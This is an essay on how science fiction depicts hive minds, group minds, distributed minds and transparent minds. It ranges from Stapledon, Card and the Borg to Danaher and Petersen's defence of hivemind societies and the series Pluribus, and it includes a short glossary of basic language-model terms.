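# How science fiction portrays collective and transparent machine or alien minds

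## What collective, distributed and transparent minds are

Science fiction writers have long imagined minds that depart from the human pattern of one body and private thoughts. Some give one mind many bodies, some merge many minds into one, and others invent species whose members can see each other's thoughts. Calling all three "hive minds" would obscure most of their differences. The warship Justice of Toren, in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), is a single artificial intelligence that sees and acts through hundreds of human bodies at once. In the television series *Star Trek*, the Borg Collective turns ordinary people into drones by replacing parts of their bodies with machinery and removing their free will. The Trisolarans, the aliens of Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), are separate individuals with a body each, but their thoughts are visible to one another.

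### Four terms and four questions

A *group mind* is several minds linked so closely that they form an additional mind. The members may or may not remain individuals. They do in Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), where the human narrator joins minds with a being from another world. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) quotes a passage in which their union creates a third mind that comes and goes and is "more subtly conscious" than either of them.

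A *hive mind* is a group mind in which the whole dominates and the members have little or no will of their own. The term is also used more loosely, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *group mind* entry gives it as a synonym. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hive Minds* entry partly distinguishes the two. Its strict sense of "hive mind" covers only the way insects organise themselves around one fertile queen, while its loose sense covers any linked minds whose whole dominates the parts. It treats Stapledon's minds as a "less hivelike" sort. Reserving "hive mind" for groups that dominate their members is useful because it separates stories about people who gain a shared mind from stories about people who lose their own.

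A *distributed mind* is one mind with its parts in several bodies or machines. The parts need not be minds themselves. The human bodies of the ship Justice of Toren, for example, belonged to prisoners. Surgeons wiped each prisoner's mind and put the ship's in its place, as a Strange Horizons review of the novel explains. Each body is therefore more like the ship's hand than a member of a group.

A *transparent mind* is one whose thoughts others can perceive directly, even if it does not choose to express them. Transparency can be one-way, meaning that one mind can perceive another's thoughts while its own stay hidden. In Robert Silverberg's *Dying Inside* (1972), the telepath David Selig reads a bookshop clerk's innermost thoughts, but she cannot read his.

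The four terms describe different properties of a mind. "Distributed" is about how many bodies a mind has. "Group" is about how many points of view there are, and whether the whole has one in addition to the members. "Hive" is about where decisions happen, and "transparent" is about who can read whose thoughts. The table compares six well-known fictional examples on all four properties.

| Fictional mind | How many bodies? | How many points of view? | Where do decisions happen? | Who can read whose thoughts? |
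|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Borg (*Star Trek*) | Countless drones | One; the drones' own are submerged | In the Collective as a whole, though it also has a Queen | Drones share theirs through the Collective |
| Justice of Toren (Leckie) | A ship and hundreds or thousands of human bodies | One | In the ship's mind, which every body carries | The ship perceives through all its bodies, and also sees its officers' emotions |
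| The formics (Orson Scott Card) | Queens and their many workers | One for each queen | In the queens | Workers have no thoughts of their own to read |
| A Tine pack (Vernor Vinge) | Usually four or more dog-like animals | One for each pack | Across the pack, with no ruling member | Members of a pack, at close range |
| The gestalt in *More Than Human* (Theodore Sturgeon) | A handful of gifted people | Each member's, and a larger one when they join | Largely in the member who acts as its head | Members, when they join |
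| The Trisolarans (Liu) | One each | One each | In each individual | Trisolarans read each other, but not humans |

Some of the table entries are debatable. The Borg are hard to classify because the Collective decides as a single entity but also has a Queen, whose role is not fully understood, according to *Borg Collective* on Star Trek: Freedom's Wiki. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, holds that there are no individuals within the Borg at all. Leckie told her publisher, Orbit Books, that narrowing the story to one segment of the ship Justice of Toren would have made that segment seem more separate than it was.

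There are four columns because they vary independently. Formics and Tines both spread a mind over several bodies. But Formic intelligence is in the queens, and the workers are mindless extensions of their will, so a worker's death barely affects the mind. A Tine pack has no such centre. When a pack of four loses a member in battle, Vinge describes the survivors as "just the three, trying to make a person", patting nervously at themselves.

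Transparency is also distinct from merging. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), however, a character reasons that once creatures can pass on a thought the moment they have it, the individual will sink into "a coherent whole". If he is right, a society of transparent minds would eventually become a group mind. Liu's aliens are a fictional counterexample. In Macmillan's *Year 3, Crisis Era*, an excerpt from *The Dark Forest*, they customarily display their thoughts to one another but still fight wars among themselves. The two ideas need separate names because readers can imagine complete openness without merging, even though an invented species cannot refute the character's claim about what evolution would do.

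### Where the words come from

The earliest use of "group mind" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), where it describes Martians who are swarms of tiny clouds. The cloudlets can drift independently in telepathic contact, "often in strict unity as a group mind", gather into a single cloud, or condense further into a jelly, so members can join and leave the group mind. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Rescue Party" (1946), a character once wrote a book to prove that every intelligent race would eventually give up individual consciousness. The dictionary traces "overmind", meaning a single non-material consciousness made up of the consciousnesses of many beings, to a 1949 story by James H. Schmitz.

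"Hive mind" came from writing about bees and is harder to date. In Bad Beekeeping Blog's *Resistance is Futile* (2016), the bee ecologist Ron Miksha recalls first meeting the phrase in Herbert Wadey's 1943 book *The Bee Craftsman*. Wadey, who edited a British beekeeping journal, described the hive mind as "a strange and mysterious collective mentality" that works out what a colony needs. But the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *hive mind* entry has a quotation at least as old. It comes from Edmond Hamilton's "The Face of the Deep", which appeared in a magazine with "Winter 1943" on its cover and December 1942 on its copyright page. The story compares some telepathic aliens with "the 'hive mind' of the bees". Hamilton put the phrase in quotation marks and did not explain it, so people who wrote about bees were probably already using it, and neither he nor Wadey is likely to have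 coined it.

The dictionary puts Hamilton's line in brackets, presumably because "hive mind" there still refers to bees, which the aliens only resemble. The first full science-fiction use it lists is again by Schmitz, in "The Second Night of Summer" (1950), where the invading Halpa have "the hive-mind class of intelligence" and most of the creatures they send may be little more than relays for reflexes. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *hive mind* to 1958, eight years after Schmitz's story. The phrase was applied to machines by 1984 at the latest, when William Gibson wrote of the artificial intelligence in *Neuromancer* that "Wintermute was hive mind, decision maker".

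The critic Dorrit Cohn used "Transparent Minds" as the title of a 1978 study of how novels present consciousness, and *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) applies her analysis to stories about aliens and machines. Cohn argued that only narrative fiction can portray the unspoken thoughts of someone other than the speaker. In that sense, every character in a psychological novel is transparent to the reader, whereas the Trisolarans are transparent to the other characters, which changes what can happen in the plot.

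### How a real insect colony works

Wadey wrote that what steers a bee colony is "not the queen or a dictator; not a committee of elders," and biologists agree on that point. Gordon (2014), in *The Ecology of Collective Behavior*, describes social insects, bird flocks and networks of neurons as systems that run without central control. In the Cornell entomologist Thomas Seeley's account, the honeybee queen is not a "Royal Decider". According to Milius's *Book Review* of Seeley's *Honeybee Democracy*, she lays about 1,500 eggs on a summer day and leaves the colony's affairs to the other bees. Ant queens have no more authority, and in some species the workers will kill a queen whose egg-laying declines.

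Many small local reactions take the place of orders. Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, in which Gordon describes three decades of fieldwork, explains how harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest control how many foragers they send out. A forager loses water in the sun, so she waits in the nest until she has met enough ants returning with food. Each of those ants searches until she finds a seed, so when seeds are plentiful, the ants return quickly, meetings become more frequent and more foragers leave. No ant knows how much food there is. To test the role of these meetings, Gordon and a colleague coated small glass beads with the scent of ants that do particular jobs and put the beads into nests. They changed what the colony did by changing how often the ants ran into the beads.

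Trails work in a comparable way. An ant that finds food lays a chemical called a pheromone on her way home, and others follow it and add more. The pheromone evaporates, but ants cover a short route faster and so refresh it more often, while a long route fades. The colony ends up on the shorter path without any ant having compared the two (Latty, 2026, *In an ant colony, the queen isn’t in charge. So who is?*). Latty also cites an experiment in which groups of ants and groups of people had to move a T-shaped object through a tight space. Larger groups did better among ants but not among people.

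No single bee seems to decide even which bees leave in a swarm. Miksha describes researchers who marked the bees of a swarm and returned them to their hive. When the colony swarmed again a few hours later, about half of the marked bees stayed behind and sisters took their places.

In terms of the four questions, a real ant colony has many bodies, and no single one makes its decisions. Its members do not read thoughts. In Gordon's account, an ant that touches another learns only that she has met an ant with a certain smell. None of this research needs to settle whether the colony has a point of view. Latty compares ants to neurons, which cannot think singly but together produce human thought. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) plays with the same analogy in a dialogue about "Aunt Hillary", an intelligent anthill whose ants are automata. If a colony were a mind, it would be a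 distributed one. The formics, whose name comes from ants, are about as far from a real colony as any mind in the table, because Card gave their queens the command that real queens lack.

### A few terms from AI

The same four questions can be asked about present-day AI systems. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, which are programs that produce text. A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software then picks one according to those odds, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

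*Model weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model behaves. They stay the same while people use the model, and they can be copied many times like any other file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone may download.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own working text. If ten thousand people are talking to the same chatbot, one set of weights is serving ten thousand instances. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that these instances are not separate machines. A single chip can process several conversations in parallel, and a single conversation can move between data centres, with one step in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. They therefore distinguish the *physical instance*, a piece of hardware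 running the model, from the *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in one conversation. The virtual instance is what people usually mean by "a copy of the AI", and unlike one of Leckie's soldiers, it has no body of its own.

The *context* is the text and data that an instance is working with at a given moment. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, which counts both the model's input and its output, up to the limit of what the model can attend to at once. Context is separate from what the model learned in training. If a user mentions an illness to one instance, another instance with identical weights has no access to that information unless a person or a program adds it to that instance's context too. Developers do give models external notes for later use, but a note has an effect only once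 software loads it into the context.

A *multi-agent system* is a set of AI instances that divide work and exchange messages. An *agent* here is a model that repeatedly gathers context, takes an action such as running a program or searching a database, and observes the outcome. The instances may have the same weights or different ones. They usually communicate in words, and a message from one becomes part of another's context.

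*Chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two uses for it: improving the model's performance and giving people or monitoring software something to review. The model generates this text token by token, the same way it generates the answer. A reader sees what the model wrote, whereas a Trisolaran perceives the thought itself. The computation that selects each token takes place in long lists of numbers inside the model, which do not appear in the text.

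## Hive minds and the loss of the individual

Fictional hive minds differ in where their will comes from. In some stories a centre commands and the rest obey, while in others nobody commands and the mind arises from the members together. This difference largely determines what the hive's enemies must do to stop it. It also affects the moral question in most of these stories, which is what happens to a person who joins.

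### Hives with a centre and hives without one

Orson Scott Card's formics are the plainest case of command from a centre, because their queens do all the thinking. In *Ender's Game* (1985), humanity survives an invasion because one pilot guesses which ship carries the queen and destroys it, and the rest of the formic fleet stops fighting. Years later, the boy commander Ender Wiggin wins the war the same way on a larger scale, by destroying the planet where the queens live.

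The same design explains how the war began. To a queen, losing a worker is like losing a fingernail, and the queens assumed that human bodies worked the same way. They killed human crews without realizing that each body had a mind of its own. Ender's teacher, Mazer Rackham, tells him this before the final battle.

The Borg began without any such centre. When they first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in 1989, their ship had no bridge and no captain, and in a later episode an officer estimates that it could keep working with more than three-quarters of it disabled. With no leader to kill, the heroes attack the link between the drones. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the android Data reaches the Collective through the captured Captain Picard and plants a command to sleep. The drones obey, and the ship destroys itself. In "I, Borg" (1992), the crew plans to send a captured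 drone home carrying an impossible geometric figure, which the whole Collective would try to analyse until it broke down. Picard drops the plan, and the drone returns with only a sense of individuality. A year later the crew learns that this sense spread to the other drones on its ship and left them unable to function together.

The film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996) gave the Borg a different weakness by introducing the Borg Queen. When the heroes kill her, the attack on their ship ends. In the last episode of *Star Trek: Voyager* (2001), Admiral Janeway lets the Queen assimilate her to infect the Collective with a pathogen. The plots mostly treat the Queen as the Collective's ruler, although she calls herself "the one who is many", which could mean that she only gives it a voice. Like the formics, the later Borg are easier to defeat because they depend on a queen.

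Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953) shows what can go wrong when a mind depends on all its members. His gifted outcasts call their joining "bleshing", from blending and meshing. Matthews notes that each has a function, such as head, brain, arms or voice. They remain individuals, so they form a group mind under the earlier definitions. When a guardian sends away Baby, who does the group's calculating, the others make her life impossible until she brings him back. Later, living in her comfortable house nearly destroys the group, because the children stop needing each other when someone else looks after them. Gerry, who has become the group's head, kills her because of this.

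The group can replace any member, even its head, whereas formic workers could not replace a queen. Gerry took over as head when Lone died. But he still resents the world, and he now has the whole group's power to act on that resentment. Matthews calls this danger "tyranny from the head". Sturgeon's remedy is to add a member, Hip Barrows, whom Gerry has badly harmed and who becomes the group's conscience.

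These stories suggest that a centralised hive dies with its centre, while a hive without one is vulnerable to whatever its members share. A command, a puzzle or a new idea that gets into one drone can reach them all. The alien nest in Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982) normally has no mind and produces one only when an intelligent species threatens it, so an attacker has no central mind to destroy until it is too late. These stories don't amount to a theory of real collectives, because authors pick the design that gives them the ending they want. Card, for example, needed a boy to be able to commit genocide in a single battle, and a species with a few queens on one planet made that possible.

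### Nightmare, fulfilment and second thoughts

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) as the first of many novels about an alien hive society. Wells's Selenites live under the Grand Lunar, a ruler who is mostly brain, and they shape each of their young for a single trade. The scientist Cavor is disturbed to see young Selenites confined in jars with only their forelimbs sticking out, so that they will grow into machine-minders. He then reflects that this is kinder than the practice on Earth, where people let children grow into human beings before making machines of them. Wells is mocking English factories at least as much as ant colonies. The Selenites have a hive society but not a hive mind, because each has a separate mind.

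Later writers were less even-handed. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, most novels about hivelike human societies present them as repugnant, and often as the ultimate totalitarian state. Its examples range from David H. Keller's *The Human Termites* (1929) to Edward Hyams's *Morrow's Ants* (1975). In L. Sprague de Camp's *Rogue Queen* (1951), the inhabitants overthrow such a state.

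Hive minds are especially frightening when they can absorb ordinary people. In Robert Heinlein's *Methuselah's Children* (1941), long-lived humans reach a planet of gentle telepaths who live in groups, each sharing a single self. Mary Sperling, who is afraid of dying, chooses to join them, but her friends still react as though they had lost her. There is no such choice in Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959), where human individualism and the insect organisation of the "Bugs" are rivals in a struggle for existence.

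Olaf Stapledon thought that joining with others could be the best thing to happen to a mind. In *Star Maker* (1937), the travellers who enter each other's minds gain "not merely addition but multiplication of mental riches", and the mind of the galaxy eventually grows out of the "harmonious diversity" of its peoples. This kind of union is attractive largely because the members keep their differences, since minds that became alike would have little to gain from each other.

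Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) is less comforting. Alien Overlords end war and poverty on Earth, and then the world's children begin to lose their separate personalities. They become a single being and leave to join the Overmind, a vast consciousness that has absorbed many species before. No more children are born, the last adults die out, and the Earth dissolves when the children leave. Clarke treats the event as both humanity's coming of age and a bereavement, and he does not suggest that the first makes up for the second. He also presents it as sad that the Overlords, who are wise and highly individual, can never join the Overmind.

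The next generation of writers revisited the war stories. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974), humans fight the alien Taurans for more than a thousand years. By the end, humanity has itself become a population of clones with a shared consciousness, and only then can the two species talk and discover that the war began with a misunderstanding. In Card's *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), a guilt-stricken Ender looks for a planet where the last formic queen can rebuild her species.

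Haldeman and Card treated the harm a person might suffer by joining a hive and an existing hive's right to live as separate issues, which *Starship Troopers* had not done. They still did not make hives attractive to join, and the life of a formic worker in *Speaker for the Dead* has little appeal. Not everyone followed them, and the Encyclopedia finds that even the more ambivalent later novels, such as Frank Herbert's *Hellstrom's Hive* (1973), usually reject the hive.

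### How far the Cold War explains it

A familiar explanation for this hostility is that the hive stands for communism and the hero who resists it stands for the free individual. Heinlein makes the link explicit in *Starship Troopers*, where the narrator remarks that the Bugs show how efficient communism can be among creatures who evolved for it. The Borg also fit this explanation, because they abolish private selves, expand without limit and regard resistance as pointless. They first appeared on screen six months before the Berlin Wall fell.

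Cold War fear of communism does not explain science fiction's hive minds in general, because the dates do not fit. Wells wrote about the Selenites before the Soviet Union existed, Keller's termites appeared in 1929, and Heinlein's gentle telepaths date from 1941. Some of the best-known stories in favour of merging, including *More Than Human* and *Childhood's End*, came out in 1953, at the height of the Cold War. Fear of hive minds was not limited to the West either. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists *World Soul* (1964), by the Soviet writers Mikhail Emtsev and Eremei Parnov, among the novels that treat the loss of individuality as a horror.

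The same image can also support opposite political readings. Viewers have taken the emotionless duplicates of the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956) both for communist infiltrators and for the conformists of anti-communist America. These objections are weaker against the more general anti-collectivist reading, in which the hive is any group that absorbs its members, because it covers the factory, the party, the army and the suburb. But that breadth makes it less informative about any one book. It also doesn't fit Stapledon, whose group minds depend on their members being different.

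### The case for joining

Mary Sperling is unusual in these stories because she joins by choice, but Heinlein gives her no better reason than fear. In 2020 the philosophers Danaher and Petersen tried to supply better reasons. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that merging minds could be one of several good futures for human beings. John Danaher explained in a blog post, *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (2020), that the paper grew out of an email conversation about whether anyone could make a positive case for merging, and he invited criticism of it, "or even ridicule".

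A hivemind society can be defined in two ways. In the broad sense, which is roughly a group mind, individual agents together form a further agent with some moral significance. Couples and companies already do this to a small degree. In the narrow sense, which is a hive mind at its most extreme, the members have dissolved into the collective. They have no moral value of their own, and nobody could recover them as separate beings.

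Danaher and Petersen think the difference is a matter of degree, along two scales. *Rational unity* is the sharing of beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. *Phenomenological unity* is the sharing of experience, so that members in some sense see or feel the same thing. A well-run firm might score fairly high for rational unity and close to zero for shared experience. To show that shared experience is not absurd, they cite experiments that pass signals between brains. They also cite the philosopher Paul Churchland, who saw no reason in principle why brain halves in different heads could not learn to communicate, as the two halves of one brain do through the bundle of fibres between them.

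They say they will defend the narrow kind. To illustrate it, they imagine a Borg-like collective that arrives on Earth tomorrow and, unlike the Borg, offers each person a choice.

Their opening argument is about keeping an open mind, which they call *axiological openness*, meaning openness about what is valuable. In paraphrase it runs:

1. If moral norms change greatly over time and between cultures, then people should be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong.
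2. Moral norms do change greatly over time and between cultures.
3. So people should be open to that possibility, and willing to consider other norms or experiment with them.

Danaher and Petersen argue that Western individualism is one of these norms, so people should be open to alternatives to it. To show that norms change, they point out that a white European man of the late 1700s would probably have accepted slavery and the legal inferiority of women. They cite histories of European moral thought and the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self as evidence that individualism is neither ancient nor universal.

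The philosopher Tim Christie offers a way to resist this by arguing that a society with fully shared experience would have a morality so different that people today can hardly imagine it. Danaher and Petersen reply that the change could be gradual, with each step justified by people's present values. They picture an implant that lets someone silently message their husband at a dull party, then one that lets a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, then one that transmits emotions.

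The argument is valid, and its conclusion is modest enough to accept. The supporting history helps it less than its proponents suppose. The end of slavery and the legal equality of women were victories for individuals whom a larger order had treated as its parts, so if the record of moral change is evidence about individualism, it seems to support individualism. The gradual route is also a problem because a person might approve of every step and still be appalled by the result. By the time the collective reached that result, the person who would have objected might no longer exist.

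The *desirability argument* is more ambitious. Danaher and Petersen reasonably hold that a way of life can be desirable despite its costs, as parenthood is, if it secures important goods and makes up for serious losses. They then name four goods.

One argument for joining a hivemind appeals to intimacy. Friends and lovers want to know each other's minds, but having separate brains always limits how well they can. To the objection that intimacy needs two people, one reply is that members of a broad hivemind would keep some individuality, and that nothing in the logic of intimacy rules out merging completely. The second part of this reply seems wrong. Two people can keep growing closer while they remain separate, but once they merge into one agent, there are no longer two people to be close.

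Their argument about problem-solving is stronger. Large teams now make many of the discoveries that lone scientists once made, and some papers contain work that no single author fully understands. Humanity may need tighter coordination to keep up its rate of progress. But all their examples involve people who remain separate and can catch each other's mistakes because they do not share every belief.

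They also argue that individualism makes people selfish. They draw on Derek Parfit, who held that personal identity consists only in overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental states, and who said that he cared more about others once he believed this. In a single unified hive, they say, impartial altruism would be perfect. The Borg, for example, show no favouritism among drones. But an agent that includes everyone has no one else to be generous to, and an agent that includes only some may be ruthless towards the rest.

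The remaining good is meaning, which the main secular theories base on a life's satisfactions, its achievements or both. Danaher and Petersen find nothing in these theories that requires a single human subject. They add that a collective might live for a very long time, perhaps forever, and that its members could share in this.

They answer three objections. One is that people cannot simply give up being individuals. Christine Korsgaard argues that whatever drives a human body contains, they have to settle on one course of action, so each body needs a single point of view from which to decide. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen make four replies:

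- Human culture already produces results that no individual planned or fully understands.
- Some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, report little sense of being the same self over time.
- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that technology could change the facts they rely on.
- A hivemind might itself count as one very large individual, which would inherit much of what people value in individuality.

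The point about technology is good. Strawson's testimony is less relevant than it seems, because he describes a weak link between himself now and himself in ten years. A hive would remove the boundary between him and other people, and he does not report any blurring there. If the hive were one large individual, it would preserve the value of individuality, but for itself and not for the people who joined it.

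The historical objection to hiveminds is that regimes which put the group above its members, especially communist ones, caused enormous misery. Danaher and Petersen reply that communists were trying to end capitalism and bring about equality, not to create a group mind, and that earlier attempts at collective unity may have failed because the technology did not exist. They also insist that nobody should impose a hivemind by force.

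The objection about consent is that there seems to be no reason to ask individuals if they no longer matter, and that perhaps no one can validly agree to stop being a person, just as no one can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that the people deciding live in a world where consent matters, so its rules apply until the transition is well advanced. They think slavery is a bad comparison because a slave still exists to suffer the loss of freedom. They argue that members who join only partially should be free to leave, while joining in a way that dissolves the self resembles voluntary euthanasia, which some people can rationally choose. They advise trying moderate forms before anything irreversible, and remark in a footnote that the Borg are plausibly villains because they never ask for consent.

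The case holds for the broad kind of hivemind, which members join by consent and can leave, but not for the narrow kind that the paper sets out to defend. Its arguments about intimacy, achievement and consent all rely on members who keep some individuality. The paper also treats joining as both a route to a longer life and something like euthanasia, which are hard to reconcile. A follower of Parfit could reconcile them by saying that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories and character, and that some of this would continue inside the hive. But anyone who rejects Parfit's view of identity, as Korsgaard does, has little reason to join.

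### *Pluribus*: a hive that asks nicely

Five years later, Vince Gilligan's series *Pluribus*, which began on Apple TV in November 2025, portrayed a collective close to the one Danaher and Petersen had imagined. In the series, astronomers pick up a signal from space that contains the genetic sequence of a virus. Researchers make the virus, it escapes, and it links almost everyone on Earth into a single mind. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, an irritable writer of romantic fantasy in Albuquerque, whose partner Helen dies during the change.

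The linked people in *Pluribus*, called the Others, share one consciousness and everybody's memories, including Helen's. They are peaceful and attentive, and they give the immune whatever they ask for. When Carol complains that her supermarket is empty, they restock it at once. When she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they deliver a real one, and they confirm that they would give her an atom bomb too. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, in The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, contrasts them with the Borg. War, racism and sexism have disappeared, but so has personal uniqueness, and he asks whether the trade is worth it.

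This hive has no queen, and like the early Borg, it can be harmed through a single member. When Carol screams at Zosia, the woman the Others sent to look after her, the shock causes seizures in every linked body on Earth, and many people die. Another immune survivor, Manousos Oviedo, later sets off the same kind of seizure with a radio signal. The Others are also weakened by their refusal to kill any animal or plant, even for food. They stretch their food supply with protein from human corpses and expect to starve within about ten years.

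Carol works out early on that the Others cannot lie. She tests this by asking one of them, Larry, what Helen thought of her novels, and learns that Helen did not much care for them. Larry also ranks the novels with Shakespeare, which may not be a lie either, since the hive contains every reader who adored them. But the Others can refuse to answer, as they do when Carol asks whether anyone can reverse the Joining, as they call it. Secretly drugging Zosia with a truth serum does not get her an answer either.

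The Others can also steer people. After Carol has spent more than a month alone, Zosia comes back to her, the Others rebuild a diner that she once loved, and Zosia becomes her lover. Carol says that they are trying to distract her. Žižek (2026), in *Pluribus*, quotes a Forbes writer who says that the Others cannot exactly lie, but can leave things out by careful wording and have no qualms about manipulation. Žižek also writes that Zosia admits to having faked her love. Faking love would be lying through conduct, but the last episode centers on a different confession.

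In that episode, Zosia confesses that the Others are working to obtain stem cells from eggs that Carol froze years earlier. The Others need an immune person's stem cells to tailor the virus to that person, and they will not extract the cells without permission, which Carol refuses to give. With the eggs, they expect to have a virus ready for her in about a month. Their rule evidently stops them from taking cells from her body without her consent, but not from converting her without it. An earlier episode foreshadows this on a small scale, when the Others repair the grenade damage to Carol's house because she absent-mindedly agreed to it in an ambulance.

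The Others fail Danaher and Petersen's conditions. No one agreed to the original Joining, and by Zosia's count more than 886 million people died in it. No one has offered the members a way out. Koumba Diabaté, an immune man, wants Zosia as a sexual companion and asks for Carol's permission. The hive is willing, but nobody can ask the woman Zosia was before the Joining. The only clear case of consent is Kusimayu, an immune teenager in Peru who joins willingly, although almost everyone else has already joined when she chooses.

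It is harder to judge whether the Others are happy. They say that they are, and they cannot lie. Yet when Koumba leaves his Las Vegas penthouse in the middle of a party, they drop their smiles and clean up in silence. Žižek finds their dormitory, a sports hall covered with identical cushions, the most depressing sight in the series, and he argues that they are no longer a community but one enormous, lonely individual. He also thinks they serve a purpose that somebody else gave them, since they are working on an antenna that will send the signal on to other planets. A defender of the hive could answer that the loneliness is Žižek's own feeling about the cushions. That would not answer his point about purpose, because the Others cannot give up trying to convert people. Their contentment is also weak evidence that their way of life is good, because the same virus produced both.

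### The chatbot in *Pluribus*

Esquire Singapore's *Was Pluribus About AI?* (2026) describes the popular interpretation among viewers that the Others resemble a flattering chatbot, because the hive has all the world's knowledge and wants only to please. Rhea Seehorn, who plays Carol, said the idea had not occurred to her during filming and that journalists' questions about it surprised her, though she now sees the resemblance.

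Gilligan says he did not have AI in mind. He told Pringle that the idea was almost nine years old and came to him during lunch breaks on his earlier series *Better Call Saul*. It began as a story about a man to whom the whole world was inexplicably nice, and the hive mind came later, as the explanation. According to Gizmodo's *‘Pluribus’ May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless*, he wrote the series before programs like ChatGPT became prominent, but he is content to let the audience find its own theme. He openly dislikes AI, and The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* reports that he and his fellow producers put that line in the credits.

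The dates support him on the premise. Apple ordered the series in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so the resemblance in the premise is a coincidence. But the writers were still finishing the season's last two episodes after a strike that ended in the autumn of 2023, and filming took place in 2024, when anyone on the set could have talked to a chatbot. The resemblance in manner might therefore not be entirely coincidental.

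The hive differs from a chatbot in that it cannot state a falsehood and will hand over a grenade on request, a kind of help that AI companies train their models to refuse. It is more like a chatbot in combining helpfulness with an aim that the user does not share, since the Others will do anything for Carol except stop trying to change her.

Critics have also interpreted the series in other ways. GBH's *In Pluribus isolation is the price of a frictionless life* (2025) treats it as a story about loneliness, and Moreno suspects it is a comment on the internet. Žižek lists an AI takeover, an alien takeover, totalitarian communism and consumer society as possible subjects, and writes that the series does not settle on one. Communism is still a possible reading more than three decades after the Soviet Union ended, but it is now one of several.

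Reviewers mostly admired the first season, though some found it slow, and Apple announced that the show had become its most-watched series. It received eighteen Emmy nominations and won six, including one for Gilligan's writing. In September 2026 Seehorn won her first Emmy, for lead actress in a drama (Los Angeles Times, *Rhea Seehorn of ‘Pluribus’ wins first Emmy for lead actress*, 2026). Filming began on a second season on 31 October 2026. The first season ended with Carol bringing home an atom bomb that the Others gave her because she asked for it.

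## One mind in many bodies

In *Pluribus*, a shock to one member of the hive reaches every other member on Earth, and none is ever out of range. Other writers limit the link between a mind's bodies. Stapledon's birds think together by radio, and Vernor Vinge's Tines do so by sound. Ann Leckie's warship uses implants and a constant signal, and the geth of the *Mass Effect* video games use a computer network. These limits matter because a mind can split into several, or cease to exist, when its link fails.

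### Flocks that think by radio

In *Star Maker*, the narrator visits planets where gravity is strong and huge tides regularly cover the land. Flight is very useful there, but an animal with a human-sized brain would be too heavy to fly. The intelligent inhabitants are therefore flocks of birds no bigger than sparrows. Each flock has one mind, about as capable as a human's, and each bird's brain is a specialised part of it.

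Every bird in Stapledon's flocks transmits and receives radio waves, and he compares these signals with those in human nerves. A flock has a single mind as long as it stays within about a cubic mile. A bird that a storm carries away becomes a simple animal rather than a small person, and all its reflexes serve to get it back to the flock.

Radio signals from a neighbouring flock can also interfere with a flock's thoughts, so the flocks value a coherent self more than humans do. On one planet, the supporters of a single world-mind defeat the individualists by broadcasting so powerfully that their opponents' minds disintegrate. The victors then reorganise many of the surviving birds into new, loyal flocks.

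Each of Stapledon's insect swarms has one mind and occupies a nest of about an acre. If a swarm founds a colony beyond the reach of its radio, the colony becomes a new mind. The insects inside a nest constantly die and others replace them, but the swarm's mind continues, with memories that grow fainter the further back they go.

### Packs that think by sound

The dog-like Tines of Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) live in much smaller groups. One Tine is not much cleverer than a dog, but a pack of four to eight is about as intelligent as a human. Vinge wrote in an essay for his publisher's newsletter that packs of more than seven are often "dopey", and that the Tines regard packs of more than ten as mindless mobs.

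Vinge originally planned to link the members of each Tines pack by radio, but an early reader suggested ultrasound, sound too high for humans to hear. A few metres of air absorb most of it, so pack members have to stay close together. In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge said he imagined the Tines as descendants of seal-like or whale-like animals that had returned to land.

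The Tines' thoughts travel through the air, so noise can stop a pack from thinking. SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep* describes an ambush by predators called wolves, which also hunt as pack minds and attack with coordinated blasts of sound. The blasts incapacitate most of the Tines but not Johanna, a human girl travelling with them, because her thoughts stay inside her head.

A pack that loses members loses part of itself. When murderers kill most of the pack called Scriber Jaqueramaphan, one badly injured member survives, but it cannot think clearly enough to name them. The ruler, Woodcarver, plans to march every pack in the castle past it and watch how it reacts, evidently expecting it to recognise a killer it can no longer describe. The survivor dies that night, before she can try, as SuperSummary recounts.

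Packs can also take in new members, which makes it hard to say when one pack ends and another begins. The schoolteacher pack Tyrathect has two members of the cruel leader Flenser grafted onto her. According to SuperSummary, she gains Flenser's knowledge and brilliance but secretly retains her own values, although Flenser's personality keeps trying to take over. Vinge points out that each member is clearly mortal, while a pack might live far longer, "with mortality a matter of contingency and definition".

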